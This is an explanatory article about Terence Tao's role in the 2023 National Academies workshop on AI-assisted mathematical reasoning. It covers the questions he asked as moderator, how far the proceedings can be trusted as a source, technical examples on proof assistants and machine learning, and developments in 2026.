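# Terence Tao and the 2023 National Academies Workshop on AI for Mathematical Reasoning

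## The workshop, its published record and Tao's role

"AI to Assist Mathematical Reasoning" was a public online workshop that the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine held from 12 to 14 June 2023. The Academies are a private institution that advises the country on science and technology. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, paid for the event. Mathematicians and computer scientists discussed how computers might help people find new mathematics and check proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao sat on the planning committee and moderated three sessions on the second day.

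Tao works on harmonic analysis, number theory and combinatorics. He has taught at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) since 1996 and won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2006. He still speaks often about AI. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026) covers a Stanford symposium that spring where he gave a keynote on new ways of working in mathematics.

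The official account of the workshop is the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), a short book of proceedings. The National Academies had asked for discussion of the state of the art, opportunities for research, barriers to using AI, and what universities, companies and government could each do about them, with particular attention to collaboration between research communities.

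Two NSF officials opened the first day. David Manderscheid, who directed the mathematics division, said that AI could transform how mathematicians do research. Dilma Da Silva, Manderscheid's counterpart in computing, stressed verification, which means proving that a program or chip meets its specification. Some of the software that engineers use for this also checks theorems, so the speakers included specialists in programming languages as well as number theorists.

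### The basic concepts

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians have reason to believe but have not proved, and often the reason is a table of numbers. In *Machine assisted proof*, Tao (2024) gives the example of Legendre and Gauss, who studied long tables of primes and guessed what is now the prime number theorem. In the theorem's usual form, the number of primes up to N is roughly N divided by the natural logarithm of N, and the ratio of the two approaches 1 as N grows. There are 78,498 primes up to one million, and the formula gives about 72,382. The tables made the pattern believable, but no table covers every N, and the theorem wasn't proved until 1896.

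Mathematicians write proofs in prose and leave small steps for the reader to fill in. A proof assistant is software in which a person writes the proof as code and the computer checks every step. Formalization is the work of rewriting a human proof in that form. Take the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even. On paper one line is enough: if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2(m + n). In Lean, the proof assistant that Tao took up in October 2023, four months after the workshop, the same argument can look like this:

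```
example (a b : ℤ) (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn]; ring⟩
```

The first two lines state the claim that if the whole numbers a and b are each twice some whole number, then so is their sum. The next two lines name these numbers m and n. The last line gives m + n as the number whose double is a + b, and Lean checks the algebra. If the last line had m + m by mistake, Lean would reject the proof. Lean does not check whether the claim itself is the one intended, so a person still has to read it and judge that.

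This fact is already in mathlib, Lean's shared library of checked mathematics, under the name `Even.add`, so nobody has to prove it again. Lars Ericson, a participant in the Lean users' online forum, said in June 2023 that the library had about 100,000 theorems. In a long proof, users can write "sorry" in place of an unproved step, which Lean accepts with a warning so that work can continue on the rest. They can also use a blueprint, a plan that splits the proof into small linked steps that different people can formalize separately.

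In machine learning, the computer fits a model to data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote down. The model is often a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that the computer tunes until the outputs match known examples. The introduction to the proceedings cites a 2021 project in which machine learning helped to connect the algebraic and geometric structure of knots. If a network given only geometric measurements can predict an algebraic property of knots that were not in its training data, the two are probably related. Mathematicians can then try to prove the relationship, since the network does not supply a proof.

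A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text to predict and produce more text. Given "the sum of two even numbers is", it will very likely continue with "even". It can also write out a whole proof, but the proof can read fluently and still contain a false step. This is why there is interest in combining language models with proof assistants, so that the model generates proofs and the proof assistant rejects any that fail its check. Autoformalization is the use of an AI system to translate prose into code that a proof assistant can check.

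### The planners and the programme

Petros Koumoutsakos, an engineer and applied mathematician at Harvard, chaired the nine-member committee. Four members were pure mathematicians: Tao, Jordan Ellenberg, Brendan Hassett and Heather Macbeth. Three came from companies: Kavitha Srinivas of IBM, Melvin Greer of Intel, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta. The ninth, Talia Ringer, is a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who tries to make proof assistants usable for ordinary programmers.

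Of the biographies that the National Academies printed, only Macbeth's and Ringer's describe any work with proof assistants. Tao's lists his mathematical fields and prizes but does not mention AI. He had already been lead organizer of a workshop on machine-assisted proofs in Los Angeles in February 2023, and had posted running comments about it on the social network Mastodon.

The committee met four times in the month before the event, on 17, 25 and 31 May and 6 June. The National Academies' project page, *AI to Assist Mathematical Reasoning*, lists all four meetings as closed. An outsider therefore cannot tell which speakers or topics Tao proposed, or whether he asked for the sessions he chaired.

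Each day ran from 10 a.m. to 3 p.m. Eastern time. Most of the first day covered the state of the art. Moshe Vardi and Geordie Williamson gave overviews, and five speakers presented case studies, two on machine learning and three on checking proofs. Sean Welleck then opened the sessions on challenges and barriers with a talk on data sets for mathematics, and these sessions also took up all of the second day. On the third day, six researchers described the technical advances they thought the field needed, and then representatives of mathematical societies and institutes discussed what their organizations could do. Ellenberg closed the workshop.

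### What Tao did there

The agenda names Tao as moderator of three consecutive sessions on the afternoon of 13 June but lists no talk by him. The version in the proceedings matches the programme that the National Academies issued for the event. At 12:30 he introduced Stella Biderman, of the open-source AI group EleutherAI, for a half-hour session on the concentration of machine learning in a few hands and the open-source alternatives. At 1:00 he moderated an hour-long session on the mathematical foundations of machine learning with Morgane Austern and Rebecca Willett. From 2:00 to 2:55 he moderated a panel on challenges and barriers with Biderman, Carlo Angiuli, Jeremy Avigad and Ursula Martin.

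In total, Tao moderated for almost two and a half hours, and he moderated more sessions than any other committee member. Ringer, Hassett and Macbeth moderated two each. Tao was the most famous member of the committee but gave no lecture, which was the normal arrangement. Apart from Koumoutsakos's welcomes and daily wrap-ups, only two of the nine committee members had a speaking slot of their own. Ellenberg gave the closing remarks, and Hassett spoke on the last panel as head of a mathematics institute.

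Tao's name still drew attention to the workshop. He announced it on his blog on 2 June 2023, and Ericson (2023) mentions hearing of it there in *AI in math reasoning conference*, a thread on the Lean forum. In a post titled *Terry Tao is hosting an AI to Assist Mathematical Reasoning workshop*, a LessWrong user wondered whether someone might use the occasion to interest him in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. A commenter, reading the agenda correctly, replied that Tao was only moderating and that audience questions would go to the speakers. Tao helped organize the workshop, but the Academies hosted it and Koumoutsakos chaired it.

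### The proceedings as a source

The proceedings are a secondhand source for anything Tao said during those sessions. Samantha Koretsky, a research assistant at the Academies who also directed the workshop, wrote them as rapporteur, the person who summarizes a meeting. Under the terms of the project, committee members could not serve as rapporteur.

The National Academies state in the front matter that the opinions in the proceedings are those of individual participants and are not endorsed by the other participants or the planning committee. It would therefore be a mistake to cite a passage as the committee's view, or to treat Tao's place on the committee as agreement with a speaker. Proceedings do not carry the institution's authority, unlike the Academies' consensus study reports, in which a committee of experts weighs evidence and agrees on findings and recommendations.

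Ellenberg's closing remarks had a twenty-minute slot, and the National Academies' summary of them fills about two pages. Nearly all of it is Koretsky's paraphrase, which preserves the argument well enough. Ellenberg took translation, exploration and understanding as the themes of the three days and expected the future to look much like the past. The only full clause quoted from Ellenberg is the remark that the present work "is new in a way that rhymes with the past".

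A moderator's questions are harder still to interpret, because moderators ask things for the audience's benefit and pass on questions from other people. The summary is good evidence that Tao raised a topic, and of roughly what he asked and whom, but poor evidence of how strongly he felt about it or what answer he expected. A topic's absence from the summary is only weak evidence that he didn't raise it, since the rapporteur had to cut material. Four outside readers reviewed the draft, two of whom had taken part in the workshop, Avigad as a speaker and Macbeth as a planner. Tao was not one of the four, so the review doesn't show that he approved the sentences that paraphrase him.

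His exact words are in the recordings. Forum members had posted links to video of all three days by 16 June. Within a month, one of them, Pietro Monticone, had put the whole workshop on YouTube and marked where each talk begins.

### What followed

The proceedings were out by mid-September 2023, and the Academies held a one-hour webinar on 26 September to expand on the main themes. Pierson (2023), in *National Academies Upcoming Webinar and New Proceedings*, forwarded members of the American Statistical Association a notice that advertised "speakers" without naming them. Lynch (2023), in *National Academies Report on Workshop on AI to support Mathematical Reasoning*, confirmed that evening that the webinar had taken place, but also named no speakers. Ringer may well have presented. During the webinar, Jason Rute, another member of the Lean forum, thanked Ringer there for compiling a document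 and asked where to find it. No similar evidence connects Tao with the webinar, as a speaker or otherwise.

Three more webinars followed on 23, 24 and 25 April 2024. In the thread *National Academies Virtual Workshop*, which began with the original invitation in May 2023, Pierson names two speakers for each webinar, none of them Tao. Adam Chlipala and Timothy Gowers spoke on proof assistants, Lior Horesh and Ravi Vakil on collaboration, and Albert Jiang and Christian Szegedy on machine learning for mathematical discovery.

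The document Rute asked about was a list of resources for people who want to enter the field, and it may have been the workshop's most practical result. Ringer began it during the event and opened it to suggestions from anyone. It covers textbooks, tutorials, forums, data sets, language models and more than a dozen proof assistants, with notes on how the main assistants differ. The differences matter to newcomers because a proof written for one assistant will not run in another, and the choice of assistant determines which library of finished mathematics they can build on. The list came to include a Lean phrasebook by Tao.

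In *Two announcements*, Tao recommended the list to his blog's readers and invited additions. He credited Ringer with starting it and many others with helping. According to the feed archive TagTeam, the post went up on 19 April 2024, four days before the new webinars began. In 2026 Tao started his own list on the blog, *Crowdsourcing a list of general resources on AI and mathematics*, citing "current events". He asked readers to send links about individual results, such as those on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, to other posts.

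## What Tao asked and said in the sessions he chaired

In *Current Challenges and Barriers* (2023), the fourth chapter of the National Academies' proceedings, Koretsky records seven questions from Tao, one that he passed on from a participant, and two remarks. Tao comes close to giving his own view only in the remarks, one on the culture of mathematics and one on the number theorist G. H. Hardy.

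### Who can train large models

Biderman, who trained large open language models with EleutherAI, argued that very few organizations could do this work. The computing alone cost $1 million to $10 million for one model, and a newcomer could face ten times that. Few people had the skills. Biderman guessed that most AI researchers had never trained a model on more than four graphics processors (GPUs), while a very large model needs hundreds. GPUs were also scarce, and Nvidia's newest chip, the H100, had had a waiting list since before its release.

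Companies kept most of the strongest models private or sold limited access to them. Biderman saw no reason to expect that mathematicians in general would ever get to use Minerva or Baldur, two recent language models for mathematics. Only eight companies had trained an openly released model with more than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and seven of them were for-profit.

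Biderman did think that open projects could put pressure on closed ones. DeepMind licensed AlphaFold2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, for non-commercial use a few months before volunteers released an open copy called OpenFold. The timing is consistent with pressure from OpenFold, but doesn't prove that was why DeepMind acted.

Tao first asked what large open-source AI efforts should prioritize. Biderman answered that they need an interested community from the start. Hundreds of people took part in EleutherAI's work every day, and the project relied on them to keep up with the field, although managing volunteers was a challenge.

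He then asked what cultural changes would encourage collaboration, and how open projects could avoid being co-opted by other interests. Biderman said that open-source developers already shared tools and advice freely, and that communication broke down mostly with for-profit companies. Biderman added that newcomers were welcome, since much of the work was ordinary software engineering. The summary contains no direct answer to the question about co-option, even though Biderman had just said that for-profit companies trained nearly all the large models.

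Tao's last question was about the US government's role. Biderman wanted it to publish a training data set. Large companies trained on whatever they could download and felt safe because everyone did it, but a small group without lawyers took a legal risk if it disclosed its sources. No public data set was both big enough to train a large language model and known to comply fully with licences. The government could also supply GPUs and teach researchers to use many at once. By December 2026 the best models with downloadable parameters were Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones.

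### Double descent and the foundations of machine learning

The next session was about what mathematics can do for AI. Morgane Austern of Harvard began with the problem of estimating how often a model will be wrong. Counting its mistakes on the training data underestimates the error rate, because training has adjusted the model to those examples. The usual remedy is cross-validation. Researchers split the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, repeat until every part has served as the test, and average the results.

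Neural networks also attach a confidence score to each answer, and Austern warned that these scores are usually too high. One alternative is for the model to return a set of labels that very probably contains the right one. A method called conformal inference can guarantee that probability without any knowledge of how the model works, provided new cases resemble the old ones.

Austern then described something that theory had not fully explained. Classical theory warns against models with too many parameters, because they can fit the accidents of the training data and then predict badly. Deep networks have billions of parameters and still predict well. As a model grows, its error on new data can follow a curve called double descent:

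1. A small model cannot capture the pattern in the data. Adding parameters lowers the error.
2. Near a certain size the error rises. In simple cases this happens when the model has about as many parameters as there are training examples. It can then match every example exactly, noise included, but in only one way, and that one fit often swings wildly between the examples.
3. Beyond that size, many different fits match every example. Training tends to settle on a smoother one, and the error falls a second time. Researchers call this tendency implicit regularization, since nobody has explicitly told the training procedure to prefer smooth fits.

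Near the peak, more data can make a model worse. Linear regression, which is far simpler than the networks Austern had in mind, shows how. Suppose a model must estimate 100 coefficients from n noisy examples. The inputs are independent normal variables with variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and the signal has variance 4. The model takes the least-squares fit, and if many fits are exact it takes the one with the smallest coefficients. Its average squared error on a new example is then:

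- 4(1 − n/100) + 1 + n/(99 − n), when n is 98 or less
- 1 + 100/(n − 101), when n is 102 or more

The 1 is noise that no model could predict. The term beginning with 4 is the part of the signal that the model misses because it has too few examples, and the last fraction in each formula is the error from fitting noise. For n from 99 to 101, the average is infinite.

| Training examples | Average squared error |
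|---|---|
| 50 | 4.0 |
| 90 | 11.4 |
| 110 | 12.1 |
| 200 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 |

With 50 examples, the model has more parameters than it needs to fit the data. Increasing the number of examples to 110 takes it over the peak and triples the error. Extra data helps only well beyond that point.

Tao asked whether people should therefore reconsider how they train models, perhaps starting with a smaller data set instead of using everything at once. Austern replied that the effect occurs in a critical range, and was wary of changing practice before anyone fully understood the mathematics. The other speaker, Rebecca Willett of the University of Chicago, pointed to curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easy examples before hard ones. Results were promising, but it was still unclear what makes an example easy.

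The regression example supports Austern's caution. Someone with 110 examples would do better to use only 50 of them, and better still to collect another 90. Feeding in the 110 gradually would not change the final result, because they have only one least-squares fit. A neural network can end up with different fits depending on the order of its data, so Tao's suggestion is more likely to matter there.

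Willett's own talk compared investing in machine learning without understanding its foundations to investing in health care without understanding biology, and gave cases where theory had improved practice. When engineers first spread training over many machines, adding machines could slow the work down. Researchers traced the delay to the messages that kept the machines synchronized, and devised methods that let them run without staying synchronized. In the closing remarks, summarized in the National Academies' *Conclusion* (2023), Ellenberg found the comparison apt because societies do invest in health care without understanding much of biology. Treatments come first, biologists then work out why they succeed, and that knowledge guides the next treatments. On this view, theory is well worth funding, but practice can advance before the theory is complete.

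Tao also asked whether machine learning has a conjecture comparable to P = NP, which has driven parts of theoretical computer science and concerns whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Willett knew of nothing so concrete and said that experiments had often led the field. Austern saw many things that nobody understood, rather than one large question. Tao had asked what young researchers should study, and both speakers recommended a firm grounding in the basics, which for Willett meant linear algebra, probability and statistics. Austern added that fields with little previous contact with machine learning, such as ergodic theory (the study of how systems behave over long periods), might have something new to offer.

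### The panel on barriers

Tao opened the panel by asking each speaker to name the main challenge facing people who use AI to assist mathematical reasoning. Avigad said it was making room for young researchers, since the field had few tenured professors, many students and postdocs, and no standard career path. Martin agreed and added that outside funding strongly motivates academic research. Biderman said AI researchers generally don't know what mathematicians would find helpful. Angiuli looked ahead to tools that mathematicians could use without constant help from an AI researcher.

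The conversation soon turned to academic credit. Angiuli said people who formalized mathematics could generally publish the work only in computer science venues, and few mathematicians yet recognized it as mathematics. Biderman said AI researchers easily collect thousands of citations. Avigad confirmed that mathematics departments care about which journals researchers publish in, not citation counts, so a young researcher working between the two fields could meet the standards of only one. Martin thought change might have to come from senior leadership.

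Tao then summed up, saying that he saw a promising trend toward a broader definition of mathematics and hoped the culture would continue to change. This is the clearest opinion the proceedings attribute to him, and it is more hopeful than what the panelists had just told him. A moderator has reason to be encouraging when summing up, so the remark is weak evidence of how fast he expected change.

Two speakers on the third day made practical suggestions. Alex Kontorovich proposed a journal attached to a library of formal proofs (National Academies, *Technical Advances Required to Expand Artificial Intelligence for Mathematical Reasoning*, 2023). Someone who made a large contribution to the library would also publish a paper about it, which a hiring committee could count in the normal way. Dimitri Shlyakhtenko, who spoke for a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, preferred to change what committees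 count. He urged mathematicians to move away from traditional measures of success and suggested that professional societies could press for this (National Academies, *Roles for Stakeholders*, 2023).

Tao then read out a participant's question about researchers leaving public institutions for companies because training AI models costs so much. Biderman replied that expertise mattered as well as money, since usually only certain companies could teach people to train large models. Avigad wanted universities to have the resources they needed, because people there can explore ideas without an application in mind. When Angiuli asked whether the problem was a lack of funds, Biderman blamed a lack of political willingness to spend them. Ringer, speaking from the audience, worried that the AI community is so large and powerful that its partners often end up working on its terms. Martin answered that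 people collaborate with individuals rather than a whole community, and that finding the right ones takes time.

In response to a question about ethics, Biderman thought that AI for pure mathematics carried less moral hazard than most applications, because nobody could use it to watch citizens, as governments had done with video recognition. Tao responded with an anecdote about Hardy. According to the National Academies' summary, Hardy was proud that number theory had no dangerous applications, then horrified when it became fundamental to cryptography, which has many military uses. Hardy can't have reacted this way, because he died in 1947, some thirty years before number theory became basic to cryptography. The recording would show whether the error was Tao's or the summary's. The anecdote's point still holds, since a mathematician can't tell in advance that a subject will stay harmless.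 Angiuli followed with a present-day example, the US Department of Defense's funding of software verification for drones.

### AI risk

The LessWrong user who hoped that someone would interest Tao in AI alignment thought the event might be a turning point for him, but warned that a half-baked attempt could put him off the whole field. A commenter complained in reply that several times a year people suggested recruiting Tao, without ever giving a reason beyond his fame for being very smart. The commenter added that the event was online, so nobody could approach him in a hallway.

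Koretsky records no discussion of alignment or catastrophic risk from AI in the seven chapters of the proceedings. The closest remarks are brief. The National Academies' *Overview and Grand Vision* (2023) covers the opening session, where Vardi mentioned the "fearmongering" around AI and Williamson said that mathematicians and computer scientists had a vital part in steering AI's future carefully. In the National Academies' *Case Studies* (2023), Johan Commelin says that the computing power neural tools need raises sociological and ecological questions. Austern mentioned errors in self-driving cars, and Willett mentioned bias and carbon emissions. Koretsky may have left out a passing comment on long-term risk but is unlikely to have left out a whole session, and the National Academies' *Workshop Agenda* (2023) lists no session on the subject.

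### The same questions in 2026

On 20 July 2026 Tao opened a two-day meeting at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington. The agenda, the National Academies' *Organizing Mathematical Knowledge in the Age of AI and Formalization* (2026), is evidence of who took part, not of what they said, but it is relevant to the 2023 question about companies. It lists the number theorist Ken Ono under both the University of Virginia and the company Axiom Math. Hassett moderated a panel on resources that included two philanthropic organizations, as well as Axiom and the trading firm XTX Markets. Biderman was on the infrastructure panel. The panel on federal perspectives had speakers from the NSF, the National Security Agency and the Naval Research Laboratory, and its moderator was from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, so military and intelligence bodies still had an interest in the field.

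Access to strong models improved more than Biderman had expected. In his August essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) cites First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions have never been online. In the second round, expert referees passed at least one AI solution for seven of the ten problems. The systems used publicly accessible models, and the computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. But Tao objects that companies keep the inner workings of proprietary models secret, which makes it hard to learn how the models reached a result.

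The difficulty with journals has also changed. In 2023 the panelists wanted recognition for an unfamiliar kind of work. In the 2026 essay Tao gives his own view, which assumes that AI becomes reasonably good at research. He expects too many proofs, a shift from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". He argues that mathematicians designed their journals, prizes and hiring criteria for a time when proofs were hard to produce. If AI systems make proofs easy to produce, the slow steps will be checking, explaining and absorbing them, and volunteer referees already do much of that work for little credit. Tao suggests that software could screen out submissions with poor verification or missing attribution, but he does not believe that it can replace human referees.

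On ethics, some mathematicians have since taken a very different position from Biderman's. The *Leiden Declaration*, which an international group published in June 2026, warns that companies sell some of the models built with mathematics for use in warfare and mass surveillance (quoted in The Next Web, 2026). The danger comes from a general-purpose model having many buyers, so it can arise even if the mathematics has no military use. In its account of the declaration's origins, Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration* mentions Martin, from Tao's 2023 panel, and traces the idea to a pub during a conference in Cambridge.

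On 11 September, Tao (2026) posted a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. OpenAI had announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem three days earlier. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems and say it could enhance mathematical study, but they object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. Solving such a problem used to be a sign of new insight, which mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn it from a textbook. When a company rushes out a solution without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work, the problem is solved but the understanding may not follow. At the 2023 panel, Avigad had said that mathematicians would value the use of AI on any traditionally recognized problem, and that the open question was which ones it could solve.

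The "misalignment" in the title is between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematicians. The LessWrong user had meant the alignment of AI systems themselves, although the signatories count their complaint among "broader alignment issues" that affect all of society.

There is little evidence that Tao's 2023 question about open projects being co-opted was an early sign of this concern. Howlett (2026) writes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only a few months earlier. Two days before the declaration, Tao wrote on his blog that the situation had become much worse and that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems regardless of their value to society.

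Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) reports that the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, published his reasons for not signing. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that ideas of understanding and proof have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb, and Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way. That is a fair answer to the fear that such proofs will be too hard to understand, but a weaker one to the complaint about rushed announcements and missing credit, because the mathematicians behind the classification spent decades on the work and wrote it up themselves.

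## What the speakers reported on proof assistants, language models and conjectures

The workshop's technical content on these subjects came from the speakers, not Tao. He chaired none of the talks described below, and the proceedings attribute no question or comment to him in the discussions that followed.

### A formula found with a neural network

Geordie Williamson, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, worked with researchers at DeepMind on a problem about permutations, the possible orderings of a list. Any two suitable orderings, such as 0213 and 2301, determine a graph and a polynomial, and the problem is to work out how the two are related.

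The graph is a piece of the Bruhat graph, which has a point for every ordering and a line between any two orderings that differ by a swap of two numbers. The height of an ordering is the number of pairs that are out of order. In 0213 only 2 and 1 are out of order, so its height is 1, while 2301 has height 4. The graph for this pair contains every ordering on a downward path from 2301 to 0213, ten in all.

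The polynomial is the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which mathematicians use in representation theory, the study of symmetry using matrices. They compute it outward from the ordering 0123, and any step may need any earlier result. It is 1 + q for the pair 0213 and 2301 and for the pair 1032 and 3120, and the graphs for these two pairs have the same shape. In the 1980s Lusztig and Dyer independently proposed the combinatorial invariance conjecture, that graphs of the same shape always give the same polynomial.

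Williamson's talk, as the National Academies summarize it, and the paper by Blundell, Buesing and colleagues (2021), *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*, describe how the team got from a prediction to a formula:

1. They trained a neural network to predict the polynomial's coefficients from the graph. It was accurate after a few days of training, but nobody could see why.
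2. They measured which lines in the graph had the most influence on the predictions. These were the lines that swap 0 with another number.
3. They therefore looked at the set of orderings that have 0 in the same place as the lowest one. The lines leading down into this set form squares, cubes and their higher-dimensional equivalents.
4. They proved a formula that adds a contribution from the set to a contribution from the lines leading into it.

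The formula gives the polynomial P in a coded form, (P(q) − qᵈP(1/q)) / (1 − q), where d is the difference in height. For 0213 and 2301, d is 3 and the coded form of 1 + q is 1 + 2q + q². Four of the ten orderings begin with 0, and they contribute 1 + q. Two lines lead down to 0213 from orderings outside that set, 2013 and 1203. These lines are two sides of a square with 2103 at the top, and they contribute q + q². The two contributions add up to 1 + 2q + q², which matches the coded form.

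This does not settle the conjecture, because picking out the orderings with 0 in the right place requires knowing the labels on the points, and the conjecture is about shape alone. Blundell and colleagues conjectured that the formula works for every division of the graph with the same geometric properties, which would settle the question for permutations. They tested their conjecture on more than a million graphs. In the proceedings, the National Academies credit the project with two results that the paper does not contain. The introduction credits it with proving a conjecture that had stood for over 40 years, and the summary of Williamson's talk credits it with proving a special case.

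Barkley and Gaetz (2024), in *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals*, worked out how the team's conjectured formula relates to several similar ones. In October 2026, OpenAI released a manuscript with a claimed proof of the full combinatorial invariance conjecture. Caselli and Marietti (2026) report in *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* that they had already drafted a paper motivated by the conjecture when the manuscript came out, and they argue that their method is worth having whether or not the proof is correct. A stronger version of the conjecture is still open, according to Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026), in *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*. They credit two language models with suggesting one of their theorems together with its proof, whereas Williamson's network had only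 helped people decide where to look for the mathematics.

### Searching for counterexamples

Adam Wagner of Worcester Polytechnic Institute used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error at earning a reward. According to the National Academies, he tried the same type of algorithm on six conjectures. The first was that in any connected graph with n points, the matching number and the largest eigenvalue add up to at least √(n − 1) + 1. The matching number is the largest number of lines that share no endpoints, and the largest eigenvalue roughly measures how densely the lines connect the points.

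Wagner turned this into a game. The program accepts or rejects each possible line in turn, and its reward is higher when the final sum is lower. With 19 points, it makes 171 decisions. The program eventually reached a counterexample.

The National Academies give 600 points as the size of the smallest known counterexample, but 19 are enough. One such graph has two hubs, each attached to eight points of its own, and one more point that joins the hubs. Its largest eigenvalue is √10, about 3.16, and its matching number is 2. They add up to 5.16, but the conjecture requires at least 5.24. Anyone can check this by hand, so it doesn't matter that the program cannot show how it arrived at its answer.

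Wagner called this case a "dream scenario", because both the game and the reward were obvious. In another case the program had to push a sum below zero and got stuck at about 0.4, but its best graph was close enough for a person to adjust it into a counterexample. The last case was a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1962 and Andrew Thomason disproved in 1989. Wagner and Gwenaël Joret also found a disproof by machine, but their graph was so messy that they learned only that the conjecture is false, while Thomason's argument explains much more.

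### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Several speakers used the Liquid Tensor Experiment as their example of what a proof assistant can do for current research. The project began in December 2020, when Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked users of the proof assistant Lean to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. The theorem belongs to a programme for rebuilding parts of analysis on algebraic foundations, and its proof was so intricate that Scholze wanted more certainty than referees could give. The volunteers finished checking it in July 2022.

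Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University described how the volunteers organized the work. They kept the code in a shared online repository, talked on the chat service Zulip, and followed a blueprint written in ordinary mathematical prose, with links to the code for each step. According to the National Academies, a volunteer could prove one small statement without understanding the rest because Lean checked that the pieces fitted together. A similar arrangement helped volunteers move mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4. Mario Carneiro wrote a program that translated much of the library automatically, and people fixed its errors.

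Adam Topaz of the University of Alberta explained the part that placeholders play. The example below states that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 6:

```
example (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have h2 : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := sorry
  have h3 : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := sorry
  omega
```

The second and third lines state that the product is a multiple of 2 and of 3, with "sorry" in place of each proof. The last line calls a routine for whole-number arithmetic, which derives the result from those two facts. Lean can therefore confirm that the result follows from the two facts before anyone has proved them, and two people can prove one each. In a real project, people split a hard missing proof into smaller steps, and keep splitting until each step is easy enough to prove directly.

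Topaz thought AI could help here even if it was weak. A program could work through the placeholders and try to prove each one. If it failed, a person would fill the gap later, as people already did, so nothing would be lost. Topaz advised leaving definitions and theorem statements to people for now, since AI was much worse at those.

Definitions are also where a proof assistant gives the least protection. Talia Ringer asked Johan Commelin, who had worked on the project, how anyone knew that the formal statement meant the same as the English one. Commelin replied that in a small project, people compare every definition by hand. This project's definitions rested on too many layers of other definitions for that, so the team formalized many familiar examples and checked that the definitions behaved as expected. According to the National Academies, Commelin said this gave reasonable confidence.

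### Draft, sketch, and prove

Sean Welleck of the University of Washington presented a method in which a language model creates the placeholders and a conventional program fills them. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) describes its implementation for Isabelle, a proof assistant older than Lean. One of the paper's examples is the claim that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a.

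1. In the draft stage, a person or a language model writes an ordinary proof. Here it completes the square: 28(a − 5/28)² equals 28a² − 10a + 25/28 and can't be negative, and 25/28 is less than 1.
2. In the sketch stage, a language model rewrites the draft as Isabelle code. It states each intermediate claim but leaves out the justifications. The model learns the format from three worked examples in its prompt.
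3. In the proving stage, an automated prover that uses no machine learning tries to justify each claim. If it fails on any of them, the attempt fails.

The researchers tested the method on miniF2F, a set of 488 problems, mostly from school mathematics competitions or at a similar level. They allowed 100 attempts per problem and did not count a proof with a placeholder left in it. On the half of the problems set aside for testing, the results were:

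| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Automated prover alone | 20.9% |
| Full method, drafts by people | 39.3% |
| Full method, drafts by the language model Minerva | 38.9% |
| Sketches without any draft | 34.0% |
| Drafts by people, but the model writes the whole formal proof | 30.3% |

The method solved 200 of the 488 problems with human drafts and 199 with Minerva's. Removing the automated prover lowered the success rate by 9 percentage points, compared with about 5 for removing the draft.

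Even drafts with mistakes could lead to valid formal proofs. Jiang and colleagues read 50 of Minerva's drafts that had done so and found mistakes in 21. In 13 of these cases the prover had found the proof largely without using the draft, and in the other 8 the model had corrected or skipped the faulty steps while writing the sketch. This is a good argument for a formal check at the end, because a reader who saw only the correct result would have trusted the faulty reasoning too.

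miniF2F can no longer separate the best systems. ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved almost all of it in 2025. Benchmarks at research level have since gone the same way. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where the best score in July 2025 had been about 5%.

### Fluids that blow up

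Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University spoke about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, and the Navier–Stokes equations, which include it. The open question in 2023 was whether a smooth flow with finite energy can "blow up", meaning some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. A much simpler example of blow-up is a quantity y that starts at 1 and grows at the rate y². At time t, y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

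In 2014 Guo Luo and Thomas Hou simulated a fluid in a cylinder, with the top half of the fluid spinning one way and the bottom half the other. The simulation suggested that the flow blows up at the wall, halfway up the cylinder, and that it is self-similar there, keeping the same shape while shrinking towards a point. If so, researchers can look for that shape, called the profile, instead of following the flow all the way to the blow-up, which no simulation can reach.

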